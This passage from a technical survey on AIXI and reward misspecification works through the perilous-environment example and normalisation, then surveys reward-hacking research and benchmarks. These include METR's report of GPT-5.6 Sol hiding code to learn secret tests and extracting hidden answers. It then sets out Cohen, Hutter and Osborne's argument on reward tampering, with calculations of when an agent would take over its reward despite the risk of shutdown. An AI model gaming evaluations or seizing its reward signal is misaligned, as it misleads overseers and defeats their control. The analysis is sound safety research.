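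### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the agent receives it. The discount at step t is 2^(−t).

An agent that always chooses action 1 has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its t-th reward with probability 2^(−t), so its value is

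Σ_t 2^(−t) × 2 × 2^(−t) = 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The agent therefore chooses action 1.

If we subtract 3 from every reward, action 1 gives a reward of −2 and action 2 gives −1. S(π) is 1 for the safe policy and 1/3 for the risky one, so their values fall by 3 and by 1, to −2 and −1/3. The agent now chooses action 2, partly because its reward per step is less negative and partly because it is likely to end the interaction soon.

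An explicit death state prevents this reversal if its reward shifts with the others. The reward in that state is then −3 at every step. Under the risky policy, the agent spends a discounted time of 2/3 there, so the policy's value is −1/3 − 3 × 2/3 = −7/3. The safe policy's value is still −2, so the agent chooses action 1 as before.

The agent's choice can change even while the rewards stay positive. If we subtract c from both rewards, the safe policy is worth 1 − c and the risky one 2/3 − c/3, which are equal at c = 1/2. With rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, the agent prefers the risky policy, which is worth about 0.47, to the safe one, which is worth 0.4. Positive rewards therefore guarantee only that the agent avoids certain death, and it may still accept a risk of death.

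### Why surviving makes AIXI more confident

These calculations assume that the agent knows the risk. AIXI has to learn it, but it can never observe its own death.

Every risky environment μ has a safe version, μ_norm, which divides the probabilities of the percepts at each step by their sum. If the agent survives a risky step, Bayes' rule shifts weight from μ to μ_norm, because μ_norm gave a higher probability to the percept the agent received. Martin and colleagues prove that no later percept can move the ratio of the two weights back toward μ.

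Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the perilous environment and its safe version, where action 2 always pays 2. If the agent chooses action 2 and survives, its weight on the perilous environment falls to 1/3. After ten such steps, that weight is 1/1025. In the perilous environment, only one agent in 1,024 survives all ten steps, but every agent that does is almost certain that action 2 is safe.

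Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its probability of death tends to zero along the path it takes, whatever the true risk. The proof assumes that μ is computable. The safe version of μ is then computable too, so AIXI gives it a positive prior weight, and AIXI's predictions converge to those of the safe version. They call this an observation selection effect, because the agent sees only histories in which it has survived.

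This can make AIXI take risks that an informed agent would avoid. If w is the agent's weight on the perilous environment, always choosing action 2 is worth

w × 2/3 + (1 − w) × 2 = 2 − 4w/3,

which exceeds the safe value of 1 if w is below 3/4. At w = 0.5, the agent chooses action 2 immediately, and each survival strengthens its preference. At w = 0.8, it always chooses action 1. Both environments predict the same rewards for action 1, so the weight stays at 0.8 forever.

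Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, it becomes sure that it will live forever on its present path, but it still believes that jumping might kill it.

If rewards are non-negative, a strong belief that departing from some policy means death can keep the agent following that policy, as the hell in a dogmatic prior does. With negative rewards, the same belief would usually make the agent depart at once.

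Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was able to, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. Other tripwires require the designer to specify a forbidden condition, which a very intelligent agent might find a way around. But Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be difficult. If an attempt fails, the agent learns to give less weight to environments in which that method works, so it may try more drastic methods.

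### The missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. The loss comes from programs that halt or loop, and they need not do so when something would destroy the agent's hardware. AIXI could also predict the destruction of its hardware without any semimeasure loss, as an endless series of blank percepts that its actions no longer affect.

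Sterkenburg makes a related objection to interpreting the missing probability as the chance that the universe ends. Predicting bits is supposed to be a universal problem because a sequence of bits can encode anything. If so, it can also encode the end of the universe, and no missing probability is needed. He regards semimeasures as mainly a formal device for obtaining a universal mixture.

In Wyeth and Hutter's alternative reading, a program that stops has made no prediction about what comes next, so its share of the probability could belong to any continuation of the history. A semimeasure ν then represents a credal set, which is the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least as much probability as ν does.

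An agent with a credal set needs a rule for turning many expected utilities into one value. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility u is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that ν assigns to a utility of at least b. For an ordinary distribution, this is the expected utility. For a semimeasure of this kind, it is the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives.

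Suppose a game has one step, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The model assigns probability 1/2 to a reward of 2 and leaves the other 1/2 unassigned. The reward is certain to be at least 1, so ν(u ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 1. It is 1/2 for b between 1 and 2, and 0 above that. The integral is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, which is also the expected reward if the unassigned probability goes to a reward of 1.

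If rewards are non-negative and can be 0, the Choquet integral of the return equals the usual recursive value. The worst continuation of any history then has reward 0 at every step, so the missing probability contributes only the return up to the point where the prediction stopped, as it does in the recursive definition. An agent that treats the missing probability as a chance of death therefore makes the same choices as one that treats it as ignorance and assumes the worst.

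The perilous environment breaks this equality because its lowest reward is 1. If the missing probability always goes to a reward of 1, the expected reward of action 2 at step t is

2 × 2^(−t) + 1 × (1 − 2^(−t)) = 1 + 2^(−t).

These discounted rewards add up to 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. Action 1 is still worth 1, so the agent chooses action 2. Even under its most pessimistic assumption, it receives at least as much as it would from the safe action. The environment never gives a reward of 1 after action 2, but the calculation allows it because the credal set includes every continuation that the agent's actions and percepts can express.

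Subtracting 3 from every reward doesn't change the choice, because the lowest reward also falls by 3. The values become −2 for action 1 and −5/3 for action 2. An agent whose rewards range from −1 to 0 has no reason to seek the end of its percepts, because it assigns a reward of −1 to every missing future step.

However, the value now depends on which rewards are possible in principle. If the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, but no action ever yields it, the value of action 2 falls from 4/3 to 2/3 and the agent switches to action 1. The death reading depends on where the designer puts zero, while the Choquet integral depends on the lowest number the reward signal can take. A designer could easily choose either without intending to affect how the agent treats risk.

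### Normalisation

Another option is to remove the gap with Solomonoff normalisation, which divides each probability for the next percept by the sum of those probabilities. In the earlier example, rewards of 0 and 1 each had a probability of 0.4, and normalisation would raise both to 0.5. Programs that have stopped then have no influence on the prediction.

In the perilous environment, after normalisation, action 2 gives a reward of 2 with certainty. The table compares the treatments. Action 1 loses no probability, so its value is 1 under every treatment, or −2 after we subtract 3 from every reward.

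| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of action 2 | Value after subtracting 3 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only histories that never end | 0 | 0 | Action 1, then action 2 after the subtraction |
| Death with a reward of 0 | 2/3 | −1/3 | Action 1, then action 2 after the subtraction |
| Death state whose reward also shifts | 2/3 | −7/3 | Action 1 in both cases |
| Lowest possible reward (Choquet) | 4/3 | −5/3 | Action 2 in both cases |
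| Normalisation | 2 | −1 | Action 2 in both cases |

There is a good case for normalising the prior when it is used only for prediction. As *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains, normalisation never lowers the probability of a sequence, so the normalised prior predicts at least as well as the original in the sense of Solomonoff's theorem.

The normalised predictor sometimes predicts better than the original. Lattimore and colleagues consider sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits may be arbitrary. Labelling images has the same structure, since each label follows from its image but the order of the images may have no pattern. They prove that the probability the normalised predictor gives to the correct even bit tends to one, and that it learns any computable pattern of this kind. On some of these sequences,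 the original predictor does not learn to predict the even bits this well. Both predictors give the two possible bits the same relative probabilities, so the original's missing probability must go to programs that stop. Since these sequences never end, that missing probability can be treated as a lack of prediction, but not as a chance of ending.

But an agent's actions can affect whether another percept arrives. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment that ends when it presses a button, and 0.001 to one where pressing the button gives a reward of 1. The normalised mixture predicts a reward of 1 with certainty. Relying on the second environment may be reasonable if the program for the first has merely failed to make a prediction, but if that program describes a real danger, the agent is ignoring a danger to which it gave a weight of 0.999.

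The prior can be normalised in more than one way. Lattimore and colleagues consider Solomonoff's method the most attractive, philosophically and technically, but Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability.

### Computability and the case for pessimism

Wyeth and Hutter find that the Choquet integral has an advantage in computability. A program can approximate the probabilities of AIXI's mixture from below, with estimates that never fall. If all rewards are non-negative, its estimates of value never fall either. With negative rewards, a higher probability can lower the value, so on the death reading the estimates of value may move in either direction.

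A designer who assigns an arbitrary utility to death after each history runs into the same problem. The probability that the interaction ends at a history h is the probability of reaching h minus the probability of continuing from it. A program's estimates of these two probabilities rise as it runs, so the difference between them can rise or fall. The Choquet integral does not use this difference. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can approximate the integral from below for any continuous, non-negative utility that it can approximate from below. They prove the same for the value of the best policy.

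The practical gain is small because the usual value function is already limit computable, which is all that Leike and Hutter's version of AIXI needs to come within ε of the optimum. Wyeth and Hutter mention one possible use, which is proving that AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, converges to the ideal agent, although this also depends on the strength of AIXItl's proof system.

Normalisation also has a drawback, since a program can no longer approximate the prior's probabilities from below. But an agent plans with probabilities conditional on its history, and Leike and Hutter show that these are only limit computable with or without normalisation. Excluding every program that eventually stops gives a prior that is not even limit computable. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts a limit-computable prior should not instead mix all limit-computable measures, whose probabilities already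 add up to one.

None of this shows that an agent should expect the worst. A value function can be easier to approximate without being a better guide to action, and Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. An optimistic agent could use the same credal set and assign the missing probability to the best continuation, which would make action 2 worth 2. Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a philosophically justified normalisation instead.

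An agent cannot steer towards good outcomes where it has no model of what its actions do, so it should expect worse outcomes there than where it can plan. This is an argument for moderate pessimism, in which the agent expects an ordinary outcome rather than the lowest possible reward at every step. Designers may still want a pessimistic agent for safety reasons, which a later section covers.

The ignorance reading better matches how the probability is lost, but the death reading suits an environment that really can end. A designer who expects such an ending can represent it with an explicit percept and choose its reward, so how the agent values that ending no longer depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. The universal mixture will still contain programs that stop for other reasons, and the designer has to decide separately how the agent should treat those.

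## Rewards that differ from the intended goal

An agent's reward signal can follow the payout rule exactly even though the rule is wrong. The house in the coin game, for example, wants to teach players to estimate a coin's bias but pays them for correct guesses. The agent maximises the specified utility û, while the intended utility u measures how good each history is for the designer. How much the designer loses depends on the histories where û and u differ and on whether a policy can reach them.

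### An error that is small everywhere

Suppose û(h) and u(h) differ by at most ε on every history h. A policy's value is an average of utilities, so replacing u with û changes the value of any policy by at most ε. Let V̂ and V be the values under û and u, let π̂ be the best policy according to V̂, and let π* be the best according to V. Then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε ≥ V̂(π*) − ε ≥ V(π*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher V̂ than π̂. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε by maximising the wrong utility, however well it plans. This is true for any prior that V̂ and V share.

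The loss can be as large as 2ε. Suppose the intended utility is 0.6 for lever X and 0.4 for lever Y, but the specified utility is 0.5 for both. Each specified utility is then off by ε = 0.1. Because the two levers are tied, the agent may choose Y, which gives the designer 0.2 less utility than X.

Small errors in individual rewards can add up to a large ε. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounts add up to 100, so if each reward is off by up to 0.01, ε is 1.

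A large error can also be harmless if û only rescales and shifts u, as in û = 10u + 5. *STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances between reward functions that ignore such changes. The distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies identically, and a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. Regret is the intended value that an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward.

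### An error that is small on average

A designer usually checks a reward function on a sample of histories, which measures its average error. Suppose a game consists of ten pulls, each of lever X or lever Y. The intended utility is 0.9 times the share of pulls that go to X. The specified utility is the same, except that a mistake in the payout rule gives 1 instead of 0 for ten pulls of Y.

The designer tests the rule by pulling levers at random. Each of the 1,024 possible sequences is equally likely, so the faulty one has a probability of about 0.001. The error on it is 1, so the average error is also about 0.001. In 1,000 test games, the designer has a 38% chance of never seeing the faulty sequence.

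An agent that knows the payout rule pulls Y ten times, because this earns a reward of 1 and the best alternative earns 0.9. The agent therefore always produces a history that came up once in a thousand tests. That history has an intended utility of 0, so the designer loses 0.9. The 2ε bound still holds, but ε is the largest error rather than the average. Here ε is 1, so the bound permits a loss of up to 2.

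A low average error in testing does give some protection if the policy stays close to the one used in testing. If a policy makes no history more than C times as likely as it was in testing, its average error is at most C times the average error in testing. This limit is 0.01 for C = 10, but it is 1 for the agent that always pulls Y, because C is then 1,024. This is the reason for penalties that keep an agent near a trusted policy, which a later section covers.

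Reward functions learned from data have the same weakness. In a common method, people compare pairs of outcomes, and a program looks for the rewards that make their choices most probable. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that with enough data, the estimated rewards become accurate on the kinds of comparison in the data. It also constructs a problem with four actions in which an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons people make.

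A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose action A has a reward of 1, while B and C have 0. People compare A with B thousands of times, but A with C only once. Under the usual model of such choices, a person prefers C to A with probability 1/(1 + e), about 0.27. If that happens, the best fit to the data ranks C above A, and the agent picks C and loses a reward of 1. The expected loss is therefore at least about 0.27, however many times people compare A with B. The average error over all comparisons still tends to zero if the estimated rewards are bounded, because only one comparison involves C.

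Zhu and colleagues show that in their problem, an agent can avoid this loss by choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value across the rewards that fit the data. The data then have to cover the best policy well, but not every policy.

Reward models in current use also make more errors on some types of answer than on others. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight openly available models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit a weakness in the reward. On average, each model scores the good answer higher in between 67.5% and 84.1% of pairs. But on a type of attack called hedge stripping, one model does so in only 21% of pairs, far below the 50% expected by chance. The largest model does worse than several smaller ones on most types of attack. Training an agent with such a reward model would push it towards the answers the model overrates.

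### Definitions of reward hacking

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. If the proxy (the reward function the agent optimises) and the true reward are unhackable, improving a policy according to the proxy cannot make it worse according to the true reward.

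Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

A proxy that leaves out finer distinctions can also be safe or unsafe. If cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

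Even the safe examples fail once the robot can choose at random. Take the proxy that ignores the kitchen, and compare two policies:

- Clean only the kitchen. The true value is 1 and the proxy value is 0.
- Clean all three rooms with probability 1/6, and otherwise do nothing. The true value is 0.5 and the proxy value is about 0.33.

The second policy scores higher on the proxy, and the first scores higher on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a pair always exists when all randomised policies are available, unless the two reward functions rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Because value is linear, the best and worst policies can be mixed in suitable proportions to match any value in between. If the two reward functions disagree about a policy's value relative to these mixtures, some mixture ranks above that policy under one function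 and below it under the other. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy does not prevent this, but restricting it to a finite set of policies can.

By this definition almost every imperfect reward is hackable, including one with a tiny ε that the 2ε bound shows to be harmless. The definition also counts disagreements that an agent would be unlikely to find. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward misranks a policy that washes no dishes but solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues point out that the robot is very unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

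*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy π0. The proxy must correlate with the true reward when the agent follows π0, and hacking occurs if the proxy's optimal policy has a lower true value than π0. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from 2022.

The game with ten pulls meets this criterion if we apply it to whole histories. Under random pulls, the specified and intended utilities have a correlation of about 0.98 and the intended value is 0.45, but the optimal policy for the specified utility has an intended value of 0. This seems closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking, because a designer who had seen only the random pulls would have good reason to trust the proxy.

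When an agent is trained on a proxy reward, the true reward often rises before it falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the pattern in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and environments with random transition rules. In each one, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward and mixed in growing amounts of the other to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward ended up below an earlier peak. The figure depends on the range of environments and rewards they chose, but it shows that the effect can occur without a specially designed example.

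Geometry helps explain why a reward that differs from the intended one can lead to a much worse policy. We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. All the possible descriptions form a many-sided solid, and a reward function defines a direction in that space. The best policy for that reward is the corner farthest in this direction. A slight change of direction usually leaves the same corner farthest out, but beyond a critical angle the optimum jumps to another corner, which may have a much lower value under the intended reward.

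### Means mistaken for ends

A person who dislikes vegetables may still choose them over ice cream to stay healthy, and an assistant that sees this choice might wrongly conclude that the person enjoys vegetables. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this example to distinguish terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are means to something else. An outcome's reward reflects how good it is in itself, while its value also includes the later rewards it makes likely. A designer who confuses the two may reward the agent for a step that matters only because of what it leads to.

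Their example has three states: a start with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. When the agent tries to leave the start, it reaches the intermediate state with a small probability and otherwise stays where it is. From the intermediate state it can move to the goal in one step, and from the goal it always returns to the start. The agent can also stay at the start or the intermediate state indefinitely. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

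Let M be 100 and the probability of leaving the start 1/98. A round trip then takes 100 steps on average, with 98 at the start and one in each of the other states. It earns 99, or 0.99 per step, which is the highest possible average.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of 5 for the intermediate step. This is M/20, the size of error that Marklund and colleagues use. A round trip now earns 105, or 1.05 per step, while staying at the intermediate step earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Any proxy reward above about 1.01 for the intermediate step would have the same effect.

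A designer could easily make this mistake, because being at the intermediate step is valuable. The table gives each state's value relative to the start, which is the extra total reward an optimal agent can expect from being there.

| State | True reward | Value relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate step | −1 | 97.0 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 |

Someone who judges states by where they lead will rate the intermediate state almost as highly as the goal. But most of that state's value comes from continuing to the goal, and an agent that receives this value as a reward at every time step has no reason to continue.

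Marklund and colleagues define a degree of conflation β, for which the proxy is, up to scaling and a constant,

(1 − β) × reward + β × value.

With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.021. They prove that any fixed positive β leads to the worst possible average if M is large enough and the probability of leaving the start is small enough. Geometrically, no policy can visit the goal often, so the space of possible policies is nearly flat in that direction, and tilting the reward slightly is enough to make another corner optimal.

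Learning a reward from human choices can produce the same error. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) imagines a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. The usual method assumes that people compare two short paths only by the rewards along them, so they should be indifferent between paths that both stop short of the treasure. Real people would probably prefer the path that ends closer to it. If they do, the method treats their expectations of future reward as rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the example, this traps the agent at the intermediate step whenever M exceeds about 1.01.

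Rewarding changes in value would avoid the trap. An agent that stayed at the intermediate step would gain nothing extra, and the changes over a round trip would cancel out. An earlier section converted utilities into rewards that are also based on changes, so an agent can't be rewarded twice for the same progress. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell for a general way to add such rewards without changing how policies rank.

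Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose reward comes from comparing transcripts of therapy sessions. Persuading a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards a cure, but a cured patient leaves and earns the therapist no further reward. The therapist might therefore repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

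They expect the problem to arise when agents can only rarely reach highly rewarding states but can easily remain in valuable states with low rewards. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they concede that real learned rewards probably do not fit their formula for conflation exactly. It is unclear how common the problem is outside games.

### What the designer expects and what the agent believes

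A designer's beliefs about how agents will act and which environments they will face affect how much harm a wrong reward does. Designers test the histories they expect. One who expects mixed sequences of pulls will test those, while one who suspects that agents might repeat one action can find the fault in the payout rule with a single game of ten pulls on Y. The designer's distribution over environments also matters, because a reward that was accurate in every simulated kitchen may fail in a real one.

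The agent's prior determines which loopholes it considers worth trying. Suppose the agent thinks that ten pulls of Y earn 1 with probability w and otherwise nothing. In a single game, it tries this sequence only if w exceeds 0.9. At w = 0.5 it pulls X ten times, and the designer gets the full 0.9. The reward function is still wrong, but the error doesn't affect the agent's behavior because the agent is too unsure that the sequence works.

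This protection weakens if the agent plays many games. By the same calculation as for the two levers, with n games left and no discounting it tries the sequence if

w > 0.9/(0.1n + 0.9),

which is about 0.08 for 100 games and 0.009 for 1,000. A patient agent will therefore look for loopholes that it thinks are unlikely to exist. A dogmatic prior could stop it from looking, but the same prior could also stop it from discovering better ways to do what the designer wants.

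Better knowledge of the world makes a fixed reward error more harmful when it reveals a policy that raises specified utility but lowers intended utility. In the example, learning that the loophole exists raises the specified utility from 0.9 to 1 and lowers the intended utility from 0.9 to 0. If the agent is 95% sure that the loophole exists but it doesn't, the agent pulls Y ten times and gets no utility by either measure. Better knowledge would then help the designer. When the error is at most ε on every history, an agent that knows the true environment falls at most 2ε short of the best possible intended value, which limits the harm that better knowledge can do.

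In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an agent's abilities affect the harm from a wrong reward. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained agents of different sizes. For five proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward, and for four of these the drop came suddenly at some size. In a traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded a high average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Smaller networks let cars merge onto a highway, while larger ones stopped some cars on the ramp for good so the many cars already on the highway could drive faster.

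Larger networks may both know more and plan better, so these results don't isolate the effect of knowledge. Another of their experiments, in which an agent set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, comes closer. The agent's proxy reward ignored the political cost of the rules. When the researchers increased random testing for the disease, the agent had better information about infections. It earned about the same proxy reward and slightly less true reward.

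The pattern did not hold in the game *Riverraid*, where Pan and colleagues rewarded an agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew the plane more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points.

### Trained models that exploit a faulty score

Large language models now often learn from automatic scores, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests why this might encourage shortcuts on science questions. If only a correct final answer earns reward, a model does better to guess an answer and check it than to give up, and a correct guess earns the same reward as a proper derivation. The paper presents this explanation as a conjecture, and the natural test would be to train models with and without such a reward.

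*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It trained models on coding tasks with an evaluator that could be exploited. Three families of base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended training with hacking rates between 45% and 50%. Visible hacking appeared only in models that, when asked directly, also showed some understanding of how the evaluator's verdict differed from real correctness. This fits the idea that an agent has to know about a loophole to use it, but both abilities appeared above a certain model size and may have a common cause. Further training to follow instructions seemed to strengthen this knowledge, while safety training could partly prevent models from acting on it.

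Other studies test models after training, so they measure a tendency to exploit faulty scores without showing which rewards produced it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models tool-use tasks that contain opportunities to cheat. Exploit rates range from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A more capable model does not necessarily cheat more. Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and cheated in 0.9% of cases.

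*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) places known loopholes in 21 text-based games, so their use can be detected reliably. Each model plays five series of three games in every environment. The rates at which models use the loopholes vary widely, partly because some loopholes are easier to find than others. A model's behaviour with one kind of loophole does not predict its behaviour with another.

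*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) runs each of eight models three times on each of twenty coding tasks and finds possible exploits in all but two tasks. More models tended to attempt exploits on the harder tasks. Some of these cases are doubtful. In one task, the suspicious behaviour was inspecting the system's build configuration, which is an ordinary part of fixing a failed build. The study also concludes from separate runs of Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer have the problems users reported earlier, which is a broad claim to base on twenty tasks.

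These rates are hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that they depend on the task and on the software around the model, and it draws no general conclusion from them about the effect of model size. It recommends that researchers report how they decided what counts as an exploit and whether the behaviour continues after they close the loophole.

The way researchers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured ability. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as any behaviour that improves the score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions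 that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. With METR's standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had evaluated.

| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
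| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model earns the specified score. Counting it as failure comes closer to measuring the intended goal, but may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks if it had not cheated. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its competitors.

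## Agents that can influence their own reward signal

In the previous section the payout rule was wrong, but the agent could not change it. A capable agent may be able to act on the cameras, wires and people that deliver its reward. It could raise its reward by changing the process that produces or reports it. Researchers call this reward tampering, and it can happen even if the designer has specified the goal perfectly.

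### Two explanations of the same rewards

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne analyse the problem in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). To rule out errors in the goal itself, they imagine a magic box that displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

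Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent can form two models of where its reward comes from. In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it is the number the camera records.

As long as nothing comes between the camera and the box, the two numbers are equal and both models predict every reward correctly, so the ratio between their weights stays at its prior value. The models' predictions differ only for histories in which the camera records something other than the box.

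In both models, the agent maximises the number it receives. The distal model wrongly predicts when that number will be high. The agent behaves as its designer hopes only while it believes this model, because it then doesn't expect to raise the number by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

A designer could try to supply the missing data by holding up the paper during training and pressing a button to signal that this reading does not count. The proximal model can fit this data by predicting that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Under that model, the agent should still cover the camera at all other times. But the exception makes the proximal model's program longer and leaves the distal model's unchanged, so a simplicity prior gives the proximal model less weight than before. Cohen would like researchers to examine whether designers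 could build up a large enough bias against the proximal model in this way.

### The argument of 2022

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward, with catastrophic results. They make six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it takes the value of information into account.
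3. Its prior does not favour the distal model overwhelmingly.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

Cohen supports the first assumption with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what earns points in each game. He thinks many economically valuable tasks require the same ability. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce rational planning, though he does not regard it as inevitable, since he has designed an agent that violates the second assumption.

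The third assumption concerns the agent's prior. A chess program is probably an exception to it, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a model in which a computer on Earth simulates the game and someone could interfere with that computer. The proximal model takes few extra bits to describe if the agent has to understand cameras and computers anyway.

Whether the agent runs the test depends on the same trade-off as trying lever Y. Suppose the box shows 0.6 while the agent works normally, and the agent considers holding up a paper that says 1. Let w be its weight on the proximal model and n the number of steps left. If the proximal model is right, the agent gains 0.4 at every step from now on. If the distal model is right, the agent loses c, the reward it misses because the test interrupts its work. The test is worthwhile if w × 0.4n > (1 − w) × c, or

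w > c/(0.4n + c).

With c = 0.6, this is the threshold for lever Y. The table also shows the threshold as how many bits longer the proximal model's program can be than the distal model's before a simplicity prior stops the agent from testing.

| Cost of the test | Steps left | Weight above which the agent tests | Extra program length that still allows a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.024 | 5 bits |
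| 0.6 | 100 | 0.015 | 6 bits |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.00025 | 11 bits |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.000000025 | 25 bits |

Halving the reward lost to the test, or doubling the number of steps, lets the prior favor one hypothesis by only about one more bit before the test stops being worthwhile. A strong prior can therefore keep even a patient agent from running the test, but a moderate one cannot. In Cohen's example, an agent considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. It would run the test only if the reward lost were below two billionths.

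The calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the test. Suppose instead that the test leads people to shut the agent down with probability p, after which it receives nothing. If we ignore c, the test is worthwhile only if w exceeds 1.5p/(1 − p), which is about 0.015 for p = 0.01. This threshold does not depend on n, because an agent with more time left has more to lose as well as more to gain, so patience helps only by letting the agent wait for a safer opportunity.

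If the agent runs the test, it finds that its reward follows the paper, which refutes the distal model. It then wants the camera to see a 1 for as long as possible. Openly arranging this is better than ordinary work only if the chance of an immediate shutdown is below 0.4, so an agent that cannot defend itself may keep doing its job. The last two assumptions remove this obstacle.

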